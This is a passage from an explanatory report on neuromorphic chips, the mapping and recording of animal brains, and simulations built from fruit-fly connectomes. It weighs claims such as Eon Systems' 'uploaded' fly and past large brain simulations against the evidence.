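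*LongSpike* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives spiking neurons a longer memory of past inputs and reports better accuracy than other leading spiking networks on several tests, including one of language modelling. That is easier than beating a good transformer. To train quickly on GPUs, it also replaces the step-by-step simulation of each neuron with a small network that predicts the neuron's whole series of spikes at once, but this takes the model further from how a biological neuron works.

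IBM instead ran an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, Granite-3.3, on its NorthPole system after reducing the model's weights to 4 bits (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025, *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*). The reduced model averaged 56.8 across 19 tests, against 56.4 for the original, so the lower precision did not noticeably hurt performance. Each user received a new token every 2.8 milliseconds.

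The model's weights, at 4 bits each, take up about 4 gigabytes, which would fit easily in the memory of one data-centre GPU. NorthPole keeps the weights and its working memory of each conversation on the chips, so the model needed 84 cards in six servers. The servers drew 10 kilowatts, and would use about 3.7 kilowatts even when idle. The system could serve 28 people at once if each conversation was limited to 2,048 tokens, or 14 at twice that length. A 120-billion-parameter model would need 440 cards, and at the same ratio a trillion-parameter model would need about 3,700.

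Efficiency also fell sharply as the model grew. An earlier 3-billion-parameter version produced 28,356 tokens a second on 16 cards drawing 672 watts, or 42 tokens per joule. The 8-billion-parameter system produced about one, partly because that figure includes the servers and fans and the larger model used more precise numbers. But counting only the cards, at no more than 55 watts each, still gives only about two tokens per joule. With 28 conversations moving along a chain of 84 cards, many cards are presumably idle at any moment. DeBole and colleagues don't compare this system with GPUs, so Modha's 72.7 shouldn't be applied to it.

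### Efficiency is not intelligence

NorthPole's scores on the 19 tests also show why an efficient chip isn't automatically a more intelligent machine. The model's answers were about as good as before because it was essentially the same model. Its knowledge came from training on conventional hardware, and even adjusting it to 4-bit weights took eight H100 GPUs up to two weeks.

Efficient hardware could still contribute indirectly. If a chip cut the energy per operation tenfold, a company with a fixed supply of electricity could run ten times as many copies of a model, or a much larger one. Hinton's account of his field suggests that more computing can produce new abilities when researchers use it to train bigger networks. But the chip would then have to train large models as well as run them, and the strongest results for neuromorphic chips are for running networks that are already trained.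 Some of these chips, including Loihi 2, can change their own synapses as they work, but nobody has used this to train a language model that competes with those trained on GPUs.

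## Can a brain be mapped and recorded in enough detail?

A neuromorphic chip needs a network to run, and that network could be copied from a brain. Copying a brain requires a connectome, a map of its neurons and the synapses between them. It also requires enough recordings of living neurons to work out how each one responds to its inputs. The largest brain with a complete map is the adult fruit fly's, which has about 140,000 neurons. Recording lags behind mapping, even in animals with far fewer neurons.

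### How researchers make a connectome

Mapping destroys the brain. Technicians pump in chemicals that hold the tissue in place, remove the brain and stain it with heavy metals such as osmium, which make the cell membranes visible. They cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. They need an electron microscope because an ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, while the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30. Researchers usually want each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, to be 10 to 20 nanometres across.

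Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. Sometimes it breaks one neuron into pieces (a split) or joins two neurons together (a merge). Even very rare errors matter, because an axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 slices if each is 20 nanometres thick. If the software lost the axon at one slice in 10,000, its chance of following the axon all the way would be:

(1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.7%

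With one error per million slices, the chance would be 95%.

People therefore check the tracing by hand. According to Schons, this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much bigger and has more branches. In 2025, Google Research described PATHFINDER, a system that proposes many ways of joining fragments and uses a second network to judge which results look like real neurons. Its developers report that it lets a project proofread 84 times as much tissue per hour. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that this result comes from a preprint and high-quality images, and that the method still has to be shown to work on other data.

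### Expansion and barcodes

Two newer techniques might make mapping cheaper. One is expansion microscopy, in which researchers soak the tissue in a gel like the absorbent material in nappies and add water, so the tissue swells evenly. If it becomes 16 times longer in each direction, a light microscope that resolves 250 nanometres can resolve details that were originally about 16 nanometres across.

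A 2025 method called LICONN came close to this. It resolved about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth, and its developers traced neurons about as accurately as with the best electron microscopy. Fluorescent labels on particular proteins also showed whether a synapse was excitatory or inhibitory. But imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours, so one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. The microscope was a standard and fairly cheap model, so a laboratory could buy many of them or use a faster design.

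Protein barcoding can reduce proofreading. Researchers use viruses to give each neuron a random combination of marker proteins. If software loses track of an axon, it can look for the same combination further along and rejoin the pieces. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, used 18 markers in a small piece of mouse hippocampus and reported that automatic tracing became eight times more accurate than with a single colour. The software could match fragments across gaps of tenths of a millimetre.

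Eighteen markers that are each present or absent allow 2^18, or 262,144, combinations. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so on average at least 267 would share each combination, and the software would also need their positions to tell them apart. Delivery is a harder problem. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a virus that can reach 5 to 20% of the brain's cells through the bloodstream, but a complete barcoded map would require nearly all the neurons.

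### What people have mapped so far

The table uses Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, with the usual count of 302 neurons for the worm *C. elegans*.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map with visible synapses | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | Whole nervous system, with about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons in the 1986 map | Complete |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | FlyWire (2024), the whole brain of a female, with over 50 million synapses | Complete |
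| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Images of the whole brain, with no settled synapse count | Under way in 2025 |
| Mouse | About 70 million | MICrONS (2025), a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | About 1,700 axons by January 2025 |
| Human | About 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex (2024), with about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses | 104 neurons at first release |

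The 1986 worm map took 15 years and combined images from several animals. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms and found that up to 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. A map of one worm is therefore only an approximate guide to another, even though the species is known for its uniform wiring.

Proofreading FlyWire took 33 person-years. In 2025, another group released a proofread map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, with about 166,000 neurons. A map of a female's brain and nerve cord followed in *Nature* on 8 June 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the researchers behind the female map also identified which muscles and organs the neurons serve. They found that the neurons controlling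 a body part usually get their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part. Weaker long-range connections link these local loops to one another and to the brain. The researchers estimated each neuron's influence by simulating signals on the map, so these findings still need testing in living flies.

The mouse and human maps are much less complete than their synapse counts suggest. Software found those synapses, and people have checked the axons of fewer than 2% of the neurons in the mouse sample. That sample is about 0.2% of a mouse brain. The human sample, which surgeons removed while treating epilepsy, is about 0.00007% of a human brain, and its images fill 1.4 petabytes.

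### What a mouse or human map would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the full cost of mapping one neuron, in 2025 dollars, fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. These are best estimates for different animals, and the lower figure doesn't apply to mammals. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron.

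In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published an estimate of what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. According to Schons, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and keep 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues give only "upwards of $1 billion" for proofreading, apparently from the same report.

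The $7 to $21 billion cost works out to $100 to $300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, well below Schons's $1,000. A likely reason is that estimates per neuron often refer to large cortical cells, while about three-quarters of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most are tiny.

PATHFINDER could change these sums a great deal. Schons gives its speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain would take:

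5 × 10^11 ÷ 67,200 ≈ 7.4 million hours

This would cost $74 million at $10 an hour, the rate Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced work. Without the 84-fold speed-up, it would cost about $6.3 billion, close to Wellcome's lower estimate. Schons says researchers could now map a mouse brain for $100 million, but that would leave very little for imaging. His other estimate, in the low hundreds of millions, is more plausible.

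A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and about 2,700 times the volume. Suppose that imaging costs rise with volume, proofreading costs rise with the number of neurons, and nothing gets cheaper. Wellcome's figures then become:

imaging: $200–300 million × 2,700 ≈ $540–810 billion

proofreading: $7–21 billion × 1,200 ≈ $8–25 trillion

The proofreading figure is probably too low even on these assumptions, because human neurons can have much longer axons. A human map is therefore feasible only if software does nearly all the proofreading. Schons assumes it will, keeps today's prices for equipment and storage, and multiplies the cost for a mouse by 1,000. That gives about $100 billion for the first human brain and tens of billions for each later one. Since imaging would then be a large part of the cost, multiplying by 2,700 seems better, and even a $100 million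 mouse map would imply $270 billion for a human.

Time and storage are obstacles too. At 10 nanometres per voxel, a human brain contains about 1.2 × 10^21 voxels. One of the fastest electron microscopes images about 200 million voxels a second after allowing for downtime, so it would take 190,000 years. Finishing in ten years would require 19,000 such microscopes. At two bytes per voxel, the images would fill 2.4 zettabytes, or 15% of one estimate of the world's storage capacity in 2025. Researchers have already compressed such images up to 128-fold without harming the tracing. At that ratio, the total would be about 19 exabytes, which large technology companies can store.

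### Recording a living brain

Researchers record individual neurons in two main ways. Electrodes inserted into the brain time each spike to within a millisecond but reach at most a few thousand neurons at once. In calcium imaging, researchers genetically alter neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does during firing, and film them through a microscope. This covers many more neurons, but usually at only 1 to 30 images a second, and the glow changes too slowly to separate spikes that come close together.

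Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to distinguish single neurons and single spikes. On *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the website that accompanies their report, they use a threshold of 95% of both neurons and brain volume. Nobody has reached either threshold, even without having to distinguish single spikes. They looked closely at only five species, but these include the animals whose brains would be easiest to record completely. One of them owns shares in Eon Systems, a brain-emulation company, so they have no obvious motive to understate progress.

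The best recordings fall short in different ways. In the worm, researchers have followed about 150 neurons, roughly half the total, for 16 minutes at 1.7 images a second. Schons explains that a crawling worm's head moves nearly twice its own width every second and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. Most of the worm's neurons probably don't spike, so the requirement to see single spikes makes less sense for this animal. In a zebrafish larva, which is transparent, a team recorded over 70,000 neurons for two hours, but only about once a second and with the fish's head held still. Another group used a protein that responds directly to voltage and took 200 images a second, but they covered at most a third of the neurons, and the published data come from a single fish.

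In mice, the record is about a million neurons at two images a second, or 1.4% of the brain. Schons assumes that a full recording would need 200 measurements a second from each neuron:

70 million × 200 = 14 billion measurements per second

The record provides two million, which is 7,000 times too few. Better cameras alone won't close the gap, because brain tissue scatters light, which keeps researchers from seeing individual neurons more than about 1 to 1.5 millimetres below the surface. Electrodes reach deeper but damage the tissue they pass through. In people, a single probe inserted during surgery has recorded about 100 neurons at once, typically for 10 to 20 minutes.

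Even a complete recording might not reveal how a circuit works. If neuron B always fires just after neuron A, A may be driving B, or a third neuron may be driving both. To find out, researchers have to activate A and see whether B responds. They can do this with optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically altered neurons on or off. The connectome reduces the number of tests, since neurons with no synapse between them probably have little direct effect on each other. A fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, but only about 0.01% of these have a synapse, which leaves about two million to test.

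For large brains, mapping is likely to stay well ahead of recording, because researchers can keep dead tissue under a microscope for years but can't do that with a living brain. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle where one of the report's authors works, acknowledged in May 2026 that scientists emulating a human brain might have to infer what some neurons do from their connections and the molecules they release.

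### What the wiring leaves open

An electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse but not how strongly it affects the next neuron. The model neuron in the earlier example spiked when three inputs of 7 millivolts arrived 5 milliseconds apart. If each input is 5 millivolts, the voltage peaks at about −58 millivolts and the neuron doesn't spike, even with the same wiring and timing.

The images also reveal little about a synapse's receptors, which determine whether a chemical excites or inhibits the neuron, and for how long. They don't show the neuron's mix of ion channels, which affects how readily it fires. Gap junctions, which connect two neurons electrically, are only about 2 nanometres wide and often don't show up in the images.

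Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that change how neurons respond, often across a wide area. The worm alone makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that often act this way. Researchers have reliable fluorescent sensors for only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides in any animal. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, appear in the images, but it is unclear how much they contribute to computation. A map shows the brain at only one moment, so reproducing how a brain learns also requires its plasticity rules, which determine how each synapse changes with experience.

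### Inferring the rest

Supporters of brain emulation think researchers can infer many of these properties without measuring each one. A synapse's size is some guide to its strength, as Bartol and colleagues' measurements of spines suggested. Software can often predict from electron-microscope images which chemical a fly neuron releases, and modellers have used those predictions to decide which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. LICONN's developers trained a neural network to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the tissue's structure alone, and its predictions were accurate on images that weren't in its training data. Neurons of the same type also tend to have similar properties, so measurements from a few could stand in for many.

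Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose mapping and recording the brains of the same small animals, learning how structure predicts activity, and applying that knowledge to larger brains. Suitable data are only beginning to appear. The MICrONS team filmed the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a piece of mouse cortex, then mapped the same piece. Researchers also recorded 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva, then scanned its brain.

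The case against relies mainly on very small circuits. A cluster of about 30 neurons controls the movements of a crab's stomach, and researchers worked out most of its wiring decades ago. When they apply different neuromodulators, the same neurons and connections produce different rhythms, and some neurons switch from one rhythm to another. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated over 20 million versions of a three-cell model of one of these circuits, varying the synaptic strengths and the properties of the cells. Many versions failed to produce the normal rhythm, but some with very different settings produced almost identical rhythms. So knowing a circuit's wiring isn't enough to predict its behaviour reliably, and a model that reproduces the behaviour may still have the wrong settings.

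In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm with light while recording others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the routes the connectome predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. Worms rely unusually heavily on this signalling, so the mismatch may be smaller in mammals. But The Transmitter reports mismatches in flies too. Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist who worked on the 2026 fly map, told the publication that the cognitive regions of the fly's brain have only weak, scattered connections to the neurons that move the body, and that it is "kind of a mystery" how those regions influence behaviour so much.

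These results are strong evidence that a bare wiring diagram isn't enough. They are weaker evidence against a map with molecular labels, because the missing signals in the worm travel through receptors that researchers could in principle label. Researchers have already matched 461 pairs of the worm's neuropeptides and receptors. But current methods can show about 20 proteins in one piece of expanded mouse brain, and Schons concedes that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of molecular labels.

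Plasticity rules are probably the hardest to infer, since preserved tissue no longer changes. Researchers would have to learn the rules from living animals and assume that similar synapses in the mapped brain follow them. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial set of plasticity data even for the zebrafish larva, whose brain is among the easiest to observe.

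## Does simulating a mapped brain reproduce what the animal does?

Simulating a mapped brain has so far reproduced only part of what the animal does. Simulations built from the fruit fly's connectome have correctly predicted many of the neurons behind feeding and grooming, even though the map omits most of the brain's chemistry. But in a test on two complete fly maps, the wiring alone produced neither coordinated walking nor stable flight. For mammals, researchers have run far larger simulations but have checked them much less.

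### Predicting the neurons behind feeding and grooming

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire map into a simulation of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. All the neurons had the same properties, and their predicted transmitters determined which were inhibitory. The strength of each connection was its number of synapses times 0.275 millivolts, the model's only free parameter.

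A resting neuron in this model has to rise by 7 millivolts to spike. An input fades within a few milliseconds while the membrane responds slowly, so the voltage peaks at only about 16% of the nominal 0.275 millivolts:

0.275 × 0.16 ≈ 0.044 millivolts per synapse

7 ÷ 0.044 ≈ 160 synapses

A single spike has to arrive through about 160 synapses to make the next neuron fire. Weaker connections can make it fire only when several spikes arrive close together.

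The researchers first activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. With the real connection strengths, MN9 fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations.

Shiu and colleagues also compared the model with living flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and noted which ones made the proboscis extend. The model predicted that 11 types would do so, and 10 of them did. It missed four others, so it was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types have no effect, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. The model's more impressive result is that it found 10 of the 14 types that worked and wrongly picked only one other. Of all 164 predictions that could be tested, 91% were correct, or 84% without the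 106-type screen.

Some of the correct predictions were not obvious from the map. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The model also predicted that a class of taste neurons that earlier work had linked to attraction would suppress feeding in response to weak sugar but not strong sugar. Activating those neurons in flies had this effect.

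Most of the errors have identifiable causes. Every model neuron is silent until something stimulates it, so switching on an inhibitory neuron has no effect. In a real brain, doing so may silence another inhibitory neuron and so allow a third neuron to fire. The model also leaves out neuromodulators, hunger and learning, and Shiu and colleagues don't expect its exact firing rates to be right.

### Using a task to fill in what the map omits

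Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues tried to infer some of the missing properties instead of giving every neuron the same ones, in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They took the connections and the number of synapses in each from the map. They assumed that neurons of the same type shared their unknown properties, which left 734 numbers to find.

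The researchers found those numbers by backpropagation, training the network to estimate motion in clips from an animated film. They gave it no recordings of real neurons. They trained it 50 times from different starting points and compared the ten versions that did the task best with 26 published studies of the fly. Together, these versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 types of neuron responds more to light or to dark, and also identified the well-known T4 and T5 neurons as motion detectors.

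Both the map and the training mattered. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown properties, the model still got the light and dark preferences right but predicted the direction of motion poorly. When the model had only the average wiring between cell types, training did not make up for the missing detail.

However, how well a version did the task was a weak guide to whether its neurons responded as the fly's do. In the best group of versions, one kind of T4 neuron preferred upward motion, as it does in the fly, and the average task error was 5.297. In another group, the same kind of neuron preferred downward motion, yet the error was 5.316, less than 0.4% worse.

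The study covers one computation in a very regular part of the brain, and the model omits electrical synapses and neuromodulators. Comparisons can also overstate how much the wiring contributes. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) compared the fly's wiring with random wiring in the same kind of visual model. The connectome's apparent advantage changed substantially after the researchers corrected for the network's starting values and used random networks that kept each neuron's number of connections.

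### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that hopes eventually to emulate human brains, released a video of a simulated fly that found food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026), the company's chief executive, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Andregg also said that the fly could not form long-term memories and that the map did not include the neurons that drive its legs.

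He did not explain the 91% figure. It matches the score for Shiu and colleagues' 164 predictions, but those came from a model with no body, so the score doesn't measure how accurately the fly in the video behaved. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* instead gave 95% and described it as accuracy in predicting the simulated fly's movements. The 95% probably comes from the 106-type screen.

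Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), posted two days after Andregg's announcement, describes how the company combined existing parts. The brain was Shiu and colleagues' model. The body was NeuroMechFly, a published physics model of a fly with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software went round a loop:

1. Events in the virtual world activated sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activated taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activated touch neurons in the antennae.
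2. The brain model calculated how the activity spread.
3. The software read the firing of a few output neurons. Most were descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Two of them controlled turning, another set forward speed and others started grooming, while MN9 triggered feeding.
4. Separate controllers converted these signals into movements of the body, which changed what the fly sensed next.

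The controllers, which their developers had already trained to imitate real flies, generated the walking movements. The brain model only determined when the simulated fly walked, how fast and which way it turned. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, but Eon used a handful and chose by hand how strongly each one should affect the body. The company compares this to predicting a car's movements from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. That is reasonable if the aim is to study steering, but it means the simulated fly's walking is not evidence that the connectome can produce walking.

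The video also showed activity flickering across the fly's visual system. This activity came from Lappalainen and colleagues' model. Eon fed it into the brain but describes it as somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affected what the fly did.

Accounts differ on how Eon connected the brain to the body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the company used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and links set by hand, and mentions reinforcement learning only as another way to set those links. The accounts may overlap, since researchers often use reinforcement learning to train a network to imitate an animal. This was hard for outsiders to check because, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit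 fly*, Eon had released code for the brain model, which was already public, but not for the new part, the connection to the body.

Eon claims much less in its technical post than in its announcement. The post says the result does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour. Philip Shiu, who now leads engineering at the company, told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

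### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that a realistic walk can reveal little about the brain model behind it. They connected the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has no legs, to a simulated fly.

The fly's body supplied 148 readings of its position and movement. The researchers mixed these at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, without matching each reading to a suitable neuron. Activity then spread through the worm's real wiring to its motor neurons. A separate artificial network read those motor neurons and sent commands to 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. Only this last network learned, through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching the joint movements of real walking flies.

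The creature walked very realistically, but Brunton and colleagues consider the model "biologically meaningless". They argue that a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's, because all the learning took place in the part they added. Realistic behaviour is therefore weak evidence for a brain model if a trained network connects the brain to the body.

The journal eLife published the study with three reviews in August 2026. Its editors called the evidence for the basic claim solid, but one reviewer pointed out that Brunton and colleagues had not run the obvious controls, which would replace the worm's wiring with a random network, a shuffled version of the same wiring or a simpler system. Another noted that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the trained network might have used a genuine rhythm in the worm's circuits. The third suspected that the same approach would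 be harder for behaviours such as visual navigation, and asked how the researchers could have recognised a meaningless model if they had used a fly's brain with sensible connections and nothing had looked wrong.

The experiment doesn't show that Eon's brain model contributed nothing. Shiu and colleagues had already tested the pathways from sugar to feeding and from touch to grooming, and Eon reused them. The lesson applies to the walking and to many later demonstrations. After the release of a new map of a male fly's nervous system, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games and controlling robots. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The creator of one game-playing fly said it was overtrained on a single song and couldn't play others.

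### Looking inside the model

The Carboncopies Foundation promotes research on brain emulation, so it does not oppose Eon's long-term aim. But its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with its own walking controller can produce fly-like movement even from random signals. The environment in the video also helped, because there was only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The foundation wants developers to compare the model's internal activity with a real fly's, including when the fly isn't performing a task. It suggests three questions.

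The first is whether the model has a working compass, since a model could walk to food without one. When a real fly turns, a patch of activity moves around a ring of neurons in its brain, tracking the fly's heading. Researchers could turn the virtual fly and see whether activity moves around the same neurons in the same way.

The foundation also asks whether the model changes state as a fly does. A hungry fly and a well-fed one respond differently to the same drop of sugar. Eon's simulated fly would fail this test because its brain model does not include hunger.

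The final test is whether the model contains the particular animal's memories. Eon's model cannot form new memories, and it can't be checked for old ones because nobody recorded what the FlyWire fly had learned before it died. This test is essential for preserving a person but matters much less for building a machine that thinks as well as people do, since simulating a generic human brain would be enough.

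These tests address the third reviewer's question better than watching the fly walk does, but developers can use them to check a model only where recordings exist.

### Running the wiring without training

Researchers can also test what the wiring contributes by comparing the real map with shuffled versions, without training either. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, using a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. They gave its 172,433 neurons the same properties that Shiu and colleagues used and placed the network in the NeuroMechFly body. Fixed rules determined how smells and approaching objects activated the senses, and how the firing of motor neurons moved the legs.

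Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour. With the real wiring, they reached 95% of the sources. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number per neuron the same, the flies reached 18%. A random walk at the same speed reached 7%, and replaying the successful fly's leg commands with its senses switched off reached 2%.

A simulated fly may navigate with its real wiring and fail with shuffled wiring even if the real wiring isn't steering it. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) rebuilt a published navigation experiment of this kind and found that a hand-written rule did the navigating. The network supplied only the odour's valence, a number indicating whether the odour is attractive or repellent. Shuffling the wiring can spoil that number, which may be enough to make the fly fail.

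Minnick and colleagues' own measurements give another reason for caution. In a real fly, an odour activates about 5 to 10% of the neurons in a layer that helps identify smells. In the model, it activated 68%, and most of them kept firing after the odour had gone. The researchers had to reduce one type of connection to 15% of its original strength to bring the activity into a realistic range. Outside the body, only 7 of the 15 known pathways they tested met all their criteria. One pathway failed because the map misses an electrical connection between the escape neuron and the jump muscle's motor neuron. It worked when the researchers added the connection by hand.

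Firing rates also varied a great deal between models, though sugar activated MN9 in all three. In Muñoz Arias's rerun of the FlyWire brain, strong sugar input made MN9 fire about 91 times a second. He got roughly half that rate from the female brain-and-cord map, while Minnick and colleagues got 1.9 times a second from the same animal's map with their own choice of data and settings.

Muñoz Arias then tested the female map and a similar map of a male. Sugar made both simulated flies extend the proboscis. When something pushed a leg joint, the wiring produced a reflex that resisted the push. An approaching shadow triggered a take-off signal in the male. But neither fly could stand up. Their front legs often alternated, but the six legs never coordinated, and the flies tipped over. Walking and stable flight needed added controllers, which the connectome could steer.

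He also shuffled the wiring in several ways. The feeding response survived when he swapped neurons' partners within the same cell type, but almost disappeared when he shuffled the synapse counts. If that holds more widely, an emulation might tolerate many individual wiring errors as long as the cell types and connection strengths are right. This is an early result from one researcher, who used only five shuffled networks in many of the tests. With so few, the real network would fall outside their range by chance about a third of the time.

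Comparisons with shuffled networks can mislead too. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) reports that random wiring at first did better than a simplified fly connectome when both evolved to control a body. Shuffling had created short routes from the senses to the muscles, which helped in that task. But *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) reports that a controller with the connectome's structure learned more efficiently than rewired and random ones. Whether the real wiring does better depends on the task and on which features the shuffled version keeps.

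### Larger simulations, weaker tests

In November 2009, Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM, which later built the TrueNorth chip, announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. It had 1.6 billion simple neurons and nearly 9 trillion synapses, and it ran hundreds of times slower than real time on one of the world's largest supercomputers. The network produced rhythms at frequencies that also occur in real cortex. However, nobody had mapped a cat's cortex, so the group generated the connections from general statistics instead of copying them from a real brain. The simulation did not reproduce any of a cat's behavior.

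Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), wrote to IBM's chief technology officer that the claim was a "hoax". He objected that the model's neurons were single points without branches or realistic ion channels, and that simulating many of them was not a breakthrough. Eugene Izhikevich, who devised the neuron model named after him, had already simulated 100 billion such neurons in 2005. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors.

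Markram was a competitor as well as a critic. Since 2005 he had led the Blue Brain Project, which tried to simulate brain tissue in much more detail, and in 2009 he told an audience that a human brain could be built in ten years. The project's best-known result, published in 2015, was a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex. It had 31,000 neurons with realistic branches and about 37 million synapses. The team placed reconstructed neurons in a virtual block and, without a connectome for this tissue, used an algorithm to decide where they connected.

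Blue Brain's model reproduced several experiments on rat tissue without further tuning, which is a more serious check than IBM's. But a small block of cortex has no senses or muscles, so there was no behaviour to test, and the model did not learn. Shiu and colleagues could learn more from much simpler simulated neurons because they had the real wiring and knew which neurons respond to sugar and which move the proboscis. The first reviewer of the paper by Brunton and colleagues calls Blue Brain a failed project and doubts that adding detail by itself brings deeper understanding. "Failed" is harsh, since the project produced useful software and data, but it closed in 2024 without simulating a whole mouse brain, let alone a human one.

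Markram's ambitions also led to the Human Brain Project, which the European Commission launched in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. In July 2014, more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott it, and hundreds more soon signed. They complained about poor management and a narrow focus, particularly after the project's leaders dropped much of the research on cognition from its core. Peter Dayan, one of the critics, called the goal of a large-scale human brain simulation "radically premature". A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics in 2015. Markram lost his leading role, and the project turned towards shared databases and computing tools. It ended in 2023 without simulating a working human brain.

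Supercomputers have since made large simulations much easier. In 2013, a Japanese and German team used Japan's K computer to simulate 1.7 billion neurons, which they connected at random to test their software. In 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications used another Japanese supercomputer, Fugaku, to simulate a whole mouse cortex. The model had 26 billion synapses, and its neurons had branches and many compartments. The researchers based the wiring on measurements of cell types and of connections between regions, not on a connectome.

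Other simulations have reached the size of a human brain. In 2012, IBM simulated 530 billion very simple neurons to test a chip design, and said that this was not a biologically realistic brain. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai published a "digital brain" with 86 billion neurons.

| Simulation | Neurons | Speed | What the researchers checked | What they did not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
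| Izhikevich (2005) | 100 billion | About 4 million times slower than real time | That a network this large could run | Real wiring or behaviour |
| IBM "cat brain" (2009) | 1.6 billion | Hundreds of times slower | Rhythms and the spread of activity | Any ability of a cat |
| IBM (2012) | 530 billion | About 1,500 times slower | Capacity of a planned chip design | Biological realism |
| K computer (2013) | 1.7 billion | 2,400 times slower | Capacity of the software | Realistic connections |
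| Blue Brain (2015) | 31,000 | Slower than real time | Several experiments on rat tissue | Learning or behaviour |
| Fudan University (2024) | 86 billion | Roughly 100 times slower | Brain scans and a visual task | Activity of individual neurons |
| Fugaku mouse cortex (2025) | About 9 million | About 32 times slower | Mainly that a detailed model could run at this scale | Learning, detailed senses or behaviour |

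Among the human-scale simulations, the Fudan model had the most relevant test. Its developers used a person's brain scans to set the connections between regions, and its simulated blood-oxygen signals closely matched that person's. But they had also adjusted the model to fit such signals, which partly explains the match. Each point in a brain scan also averages over a very large number of neurons, and many different patterns of firing could produce the same average. None of the model's 47.8 trillion synapses came from a synapse-level brain map, and that total is between 15% and 27% of AI Impacts' estimate for a human brain.

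## Can the brain's working principles be extracted from its circuits?

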